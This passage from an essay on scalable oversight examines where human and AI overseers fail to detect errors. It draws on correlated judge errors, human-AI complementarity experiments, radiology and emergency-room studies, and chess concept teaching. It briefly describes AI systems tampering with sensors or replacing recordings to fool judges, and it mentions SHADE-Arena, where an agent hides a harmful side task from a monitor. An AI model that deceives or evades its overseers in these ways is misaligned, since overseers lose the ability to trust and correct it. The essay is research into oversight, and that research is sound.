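Better tests exist, such as the Miller–Rabin test, which also checks smaller powers. For 561, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67, and 67² leaves remainder 1. When n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1, so 561 can't be prime. The example is therefore not a true case of indistinguishable mechanisms, and ARC knew of no such case. But mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they found a test that caught every Carmichael number, so an AI system might likewise learn the weaker test and never the stronger one.

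ARC hoped that a general method could separate any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. The essay's author put the chance that some such theorem is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering at roughly 20%. If no method exists, the system itself may be unable to tell tampering from success. Debate would then fail for much the same reason it fails on obfuscated arguments, since neither debater could tell which mechanism was at work. Rewarding honest answers would not help either, because training can't teach a system to report a distinction it cannot make efficiently.

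One of ARC's fallback options is to add so many independent sensors that deceiving all of them would be harder than doing the task. A judge would then only have to decide whether a given set of recordings could be the result of tampering, and could reject anything doubtful. ARC worries that an AI system could still replace all the recordings if it controlled the place where they end up.

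## Where human overseers differ from a class of tests

A fixed class of tests is only a rough model of human overseers. Some of the differences make oversight easier than the mathematics implies, and others make it harder.

### Organisations combine judgments badly

The hardcore lemma assumes that every committee in F' fails on a question, and real organisations try only a few of the possible committees.

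Reviewers who share errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent reviewers. If every pair of k reviewers has errors with correlation ρ, their average verdict is as noisy as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, so they are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for its panel of nine, and at that level even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect less than one such item if their errors were independent.

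*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, find mistakes the judges share, and choose a voting method. Like boosting, this requires ground truth.

An organisation may be unable to find a good way to combine human and model judgements even when one exists. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 paid, non-expert online raters with the language model GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents, factual claims and signs of deception. The raters' majority vote was right on 49.9% of the test questions and the model on 68.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on about 78%.

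The researchers' actual rules, which compared the people's confidence with the model's, reached 69.3%. This was a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9, and the study was too small to show that the gain was real. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

Other experiments support this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Combining them helped when the person was better alone (+0.46) and hurt when the AI was better alone (−0.54), as is usually the case when someone oversees a more capable system.

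### Errors that lean one way

Averaging does not remove systematic errors, but if a reviewer is reliably wrong, their verdicts become useful once someone reverses them. Until then, relying on those verdicts is worse than flipping a coin.

The company in the earlier example has 1,000 software changes, half of them faulty. A safe change earns 100 and a faulty one costs 150. Suppose the company's reviewer is right about only 30% of the safe changes and 30% of the faulty ones.

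| Rule | Safe changes deployed | Faulty changes deployed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin, on average | 250 | 250 | −12,500 |
| Follow the reviewer | 150 | 350 | −37,500 |
| Do the opposite | 350 | 150 | 12,500 |

Following the reviewer loses three times as much as flipping a coin, and doing the opposite is the only profitable rule in the table. Adding reviewers with the same bias makes the majority less accurate. If nine reviewers are each right 30% of the time and err independently, their majority is right only about 10% of the time.

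The measurement also has to be recent. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on approval turned the evaluators' verdicts on one task from weakly informative to misleading. An organisation that measured its evaluators only before the training would afterwards have counted their approval as evidence for an answer when it was evidence against it.

Accuracy below one half does not by itself show that a judge is misleading. Xu and colleagues took one of their deception sets from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Raters judged whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. Individuals were right 43.8% of the time, and the majority vote was right on 42.2% of 64 transcripts.

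About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so a rater who ignored the content and called a random 32% of them suspicious would also have been right about 43.8% of the time. One who called every transcript suspicious would have been right 67% of the time, more often than the model (57.8%). So the raters may have had no signal at all, or a weak signal combined with too much trust. To tell which, one needs to know what share of the deceptive transcripts the raters flagged and what share of the honest ones they flagged.

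### People know things that the input leaves out

Every judge in F works from the same input, whereas a doctor also sees the patient, and an experienced engineer may remember who wrote the code. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a test of whether such knowledge adds anything. They reverse the roles used so far, so F is a class of prediction algorithms and the human expert is outside it.

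1. Divide the inputs into a multicalibrated partition for F, in which every algorithm has a covariance of at most α with the outcome within each piece.
2. In each piece, measure the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcome.
3. Where it isn't zero, fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's prediction, and use that line for new cases in the piece.

Let C be the covariance in a piece. Alur and colleagues prove that the fitted line's average squared error in that piece is at least 4C² − 2α lower than that of any algorithm in F. Where the expert has no signal, the line is flat, so the method ignores the expert.

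A second theorem turns this into a test of the expert, for algorithms that answer only yes or no. If the expert's opinion about a piece gives no further information about the outcome once the answer of some algorithm in F is known, then C is at most √(α/2). So if α is 0.005, a covariance above 0.05 shows that no algorithm in F can account for the expert's signal.

What this shows about the expert depends on the choice of F. If F is a set of models that a hospital could realistically use, the expert may have extra information, apply a rule that F lacks, or both. But Alur and colleagues point out that F can also represent the limits of the expert's own thinking (bounded rationality), for example by containing every function that a circuit of limited size can compute. An expert who beats this F must have information from outside the data, because F already includes everything the expert could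 have worked out from the data. The overseer classes in the earlier sections have this second meaning.

### The X-ray result

The main experiment concerned atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. F consisted of eight leading algorithms from a public competition, and the test used 500 chest X-rays. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were compared with the algorithms. Over all 500 X-rays, these three radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well.

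For 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms said yes. Their answers never varied within this group, so they had no signal there, while all three radiologists had some. The published rates fit a group with 106 patients who had the condition and 42 who did not:

| Judge | Right on the 106 with the condition | Right on the 42 without | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
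| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The claim that human judgment can improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients refers to this group. The improvement is in correlation with the truth, while the number of correct answers barely changed for two radiologists and fell for the third.

The signal is still useful. Without a radiologist, the best available estimate for everyone in the group is a 72% chance of atelectasis. If Radiologist 1 says yes, the chance rises to 79%, and if the answer is no, it falls to 49%. A hospital that treats only patients with a chance above 60% would then treat those who got a yes and not those who got a no.

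The experiment is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it might seem. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from reading it differently, and a better ninth algorithm might have matched them. Because other radiologists supplied the correct answers, the three competing radiologists may have scored well partly by sharing their profession's habits. The results were similar for two of the four other conditions tested, and the sample was too small to tell for the other two.

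In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. A predictor multicalibrated for a large class of simple decision trees was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best group of guessers. Even so, people's guesses correlated with the outcome within every nonempty piece of the partition.

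### Emergency doctors

The successor paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The algorithmic alternative was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score computed from nine facts about the patient.

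The doctors admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need hospital care and 76% of those who didn't, a difference of 23 points, so they had a real signal. They also leaned heavily towards caution, which is reasonable when a missed case can be fatal. That caution helps explain their low accuracy. They made the right decision for 55% of patients, while sending everyone home would have been right for about 58% and admitting only those with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%.

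To look for knowledge beyond the score, the researchers first grouped patients whose nine facts were identical. Most of the 669 groups had only a handful of patients, too few to show where the doctors were adding information. The researchers then built a partition with only seven pieces that was multicalibrated for simple decision trees. The doctors' decisions still correlated with patients' outcomes within those pieces.

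However, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the mean squared error only slightly on 724 patients held back for testing, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The partition was more useful for deciding when to consult the doctor. One policy consulted the doctor in one of the seven pieces and automated 86% of decisions. Among patients who didn't need hospital care, it reduced the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it caught 97.4% of the patients who did need care, below the guidelines' minimum of 99% for an automated rule.

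These tests assume that the expert's prediction doesn't change the outcome. When it does, records alone may not show whether the expert is using private knowledge. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, proves this by constructing two situations that produce identical records, though the expert targets help well in only one of them. The researchers therefore also read the advisers' notes on their conversations with students.

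An overseer's private knowledge makes oversight easier, because the overseer may do better than chance where a model based on the input alone predicts only chance. But a system can also know more than its overseer, as when auditors who had only the manuscript of an AI-produced study did little better than chance.

### Teaching grandmasters new chess concepts

The class F is fixed, but human overseers learn. As they do, some questions that were hard for the original F become easier, and the no-signal region shrinks or moves.

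Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn from a system that is stronger than they are. They used AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any person. They searched its internal representations for directions corresponding to plans. They kept the directions that contained information missing from human games and that a second AI system could learn from examples.

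Four grandmasters took part, all rated above 2600. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

1. The grandmaster chose a move in each puzzle.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's calculations.
3. The grandmaster chose moves in new puzzles on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of puzzles below follow from the published percentages.

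| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four improved, but the smallest gain was a single puzzle. There was no control group, and the puzzles in the last phase may have been easier.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood some of the plans. In one position AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to make the opponent push a pawn, then retreated. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained how the pushed pawn became a weakness.

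Another concept, which put space ahead of recovering a lost pawn, did not transfer. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one. In the last phase, some players also wrote down AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

A person can learn to match a stronger system's answers without being able to judge them. If AlphaZero had been wrong in a consistent way, a student who copied it would have scored just as well. The grandmasters had some protection because they could follow the calculations and see where a line of play led. An overseer who learns only from the system being overseen, and can't check its reasons, might learn to approve its mistakes.

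### Time and tools

Extra time and better tools also enlarge F. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. People could recognise these mistakes once the checker flagged them, so they were not in a no-signal region for people using the tool. But the checker found only 60% of the 90 errors the researchers had planted, so many others would have stayed hidden.

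Help can also pull people towards the system's answers. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones that matter for an overseer, the rise was only 5.3 points and was not significant.

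In another kind of help, the model split each question into parts and sent people the parts where it had low confidence. This improved accuracy on long documents and factual searches but failed on the deception questions. The model had split up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) re-examined an experiment with radiologists. Among those with similar unaided accuracy, the ones whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from AI assistance. They may have known better when to rely on it, but the analysis shows only an association.

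### Questions without a fixed answer

The lemmas assume that every input has a correct answer. Many things people judge, such as whether a business plan is good, have no answer that all competent judges would accept.

Part of the mathematics still applies. The loop that builds the simulator h only requires the truth g to lie between 0 and 1, so g can be the share of experts who would say yes. If that share is 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 is right. But the usual definition of hardness becomes misleading. If an organisation treats one randomly chosen expert's verdict as the truth, every judge will be wrong at least 30% of the time on that question, even if they have missed nothing.

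*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Expert graders compared the models' work with work by people, and two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. If every comparison had two possible verdicts and all were equally contentious, each expert would side with the majority about 82% of the time. Any study that used the majority verdict as ground truth would count the other 18% as errors.

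Graders agreed most when judging the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's. As models improve, graders may therefore agree less, and the overseer has to work out whether the answers have become harder to judge or are now equally good.

A fixed answer key can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used riddles from many cultures, some with several valid answers. Individual AI judges rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of those that matched it.

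Agreement with a machine isn't conclusive either. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with one another. This was because the AI rated the best models too high and the worst too low, and the larger spread strengthened the correlation.

### Do human and AI judges err on the same cases?

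An AI assistant enlarges F only where it makes different errors from the people it helps. How much their errors differ depends on the task.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at telling real legal evidence from AI-generated images. Across 999 images, the correlation between whether one model was right and whether another was right ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. Xu and colleagues' results imply a similar correlation of about 0.29, because their human majority was right on about 60% of the questions that the model got right and about 29% of those it got wrong.

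Human and model errors overlap more in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models make similar errors on individual problems, including pairs that differ by a single word. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found similar categories of error in both, although the order of the problems affected people more.

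AI judges are a poor check on each other. *CulturalRiddles* found that its judges shared about two thirds of their errors and were lenient towards the strongest models. Together they accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

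*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in older research. Part of such a correlation comes from the events themselves, since two forecasters who both say 50% make the same error whatever happens. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that the models share a blind spot.

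### What would count as a measured region

Nobody has measured F, δ or ε for human overseers. The lemma shows what follows if a question is δ-hard for F', but it doesn't show that any particular task is. Experiments can only give upper bounds on δ, because an untried committee might do better. Complexity theorists have the same problem with natural questions such as factoring, whose hardness they assume without proof.

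Reports of experts performing at chance don't fill the gap. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies in which surgeons, clinicians and university teachers had trouble telling AI-written text from human writing. In one, 63 lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, which is slightly better than chance. These studies also test whether people can tell who wrote a text, and a grader who can't may still be able to tell whether the text is correct.

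A convincing measurement of a human no-signal region would need several things:

- The test would have to use ground truth, such as the result of an experiment or a later outcome.
- The researchers would have to fix the region in advance and test it on new cases. Otherwise they could simply assemble one from a single reviewer's past mistakes.
- It would need equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and enough of them. By the earlier formula for the margin of error, showing that accuracy is within one point of one half takes about 9,600 independent verdicts.
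- Reviewers would have to try their best methods, with enough time, their usual tools and the chance to pool what they found. A failure after three minutes alone describes a much smaller class.
- A stronger judge would need to have signal on the same cases, to show that the answers are not simply unpredictable.
- The region would have to survive some training with feedback. If it doesn't, it describes the reviewers only as they were on the day of the test.

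The 148 X-rays come close to this for algorithms. None of the eight had any signal there, but the radiologists did. A human version would put reviewers in place of the algorithms and a more capable system in place of the radiologists. Even then, the result would cover only the methods the reviewers tried.

| What the lemmas assume | How people differ | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The question is hard for every committee in F' | Organisations try few combinations, and reviewers share errors | Harder, because mistakes can persist even where a good committee exists |
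| For every judge, F also contains its opposite | People often lean one way, and nobody reverses their verdicts | Harder until someone measures the lean, easier afterwards |
| Judges use only the input | People may know more than the input contains, or less than the system does | Easier in the first case, harder in the second |
| F is fixed | People learn, take longer and use tools | Usually easier, but harder if they learn the system's mistakes |
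| Every input has one correct answer | Experts disagree | Harder, because disagreement looks like error |
| The question is δ-hard, for a known F and δ | Nobody has measured either for people | Unknown |
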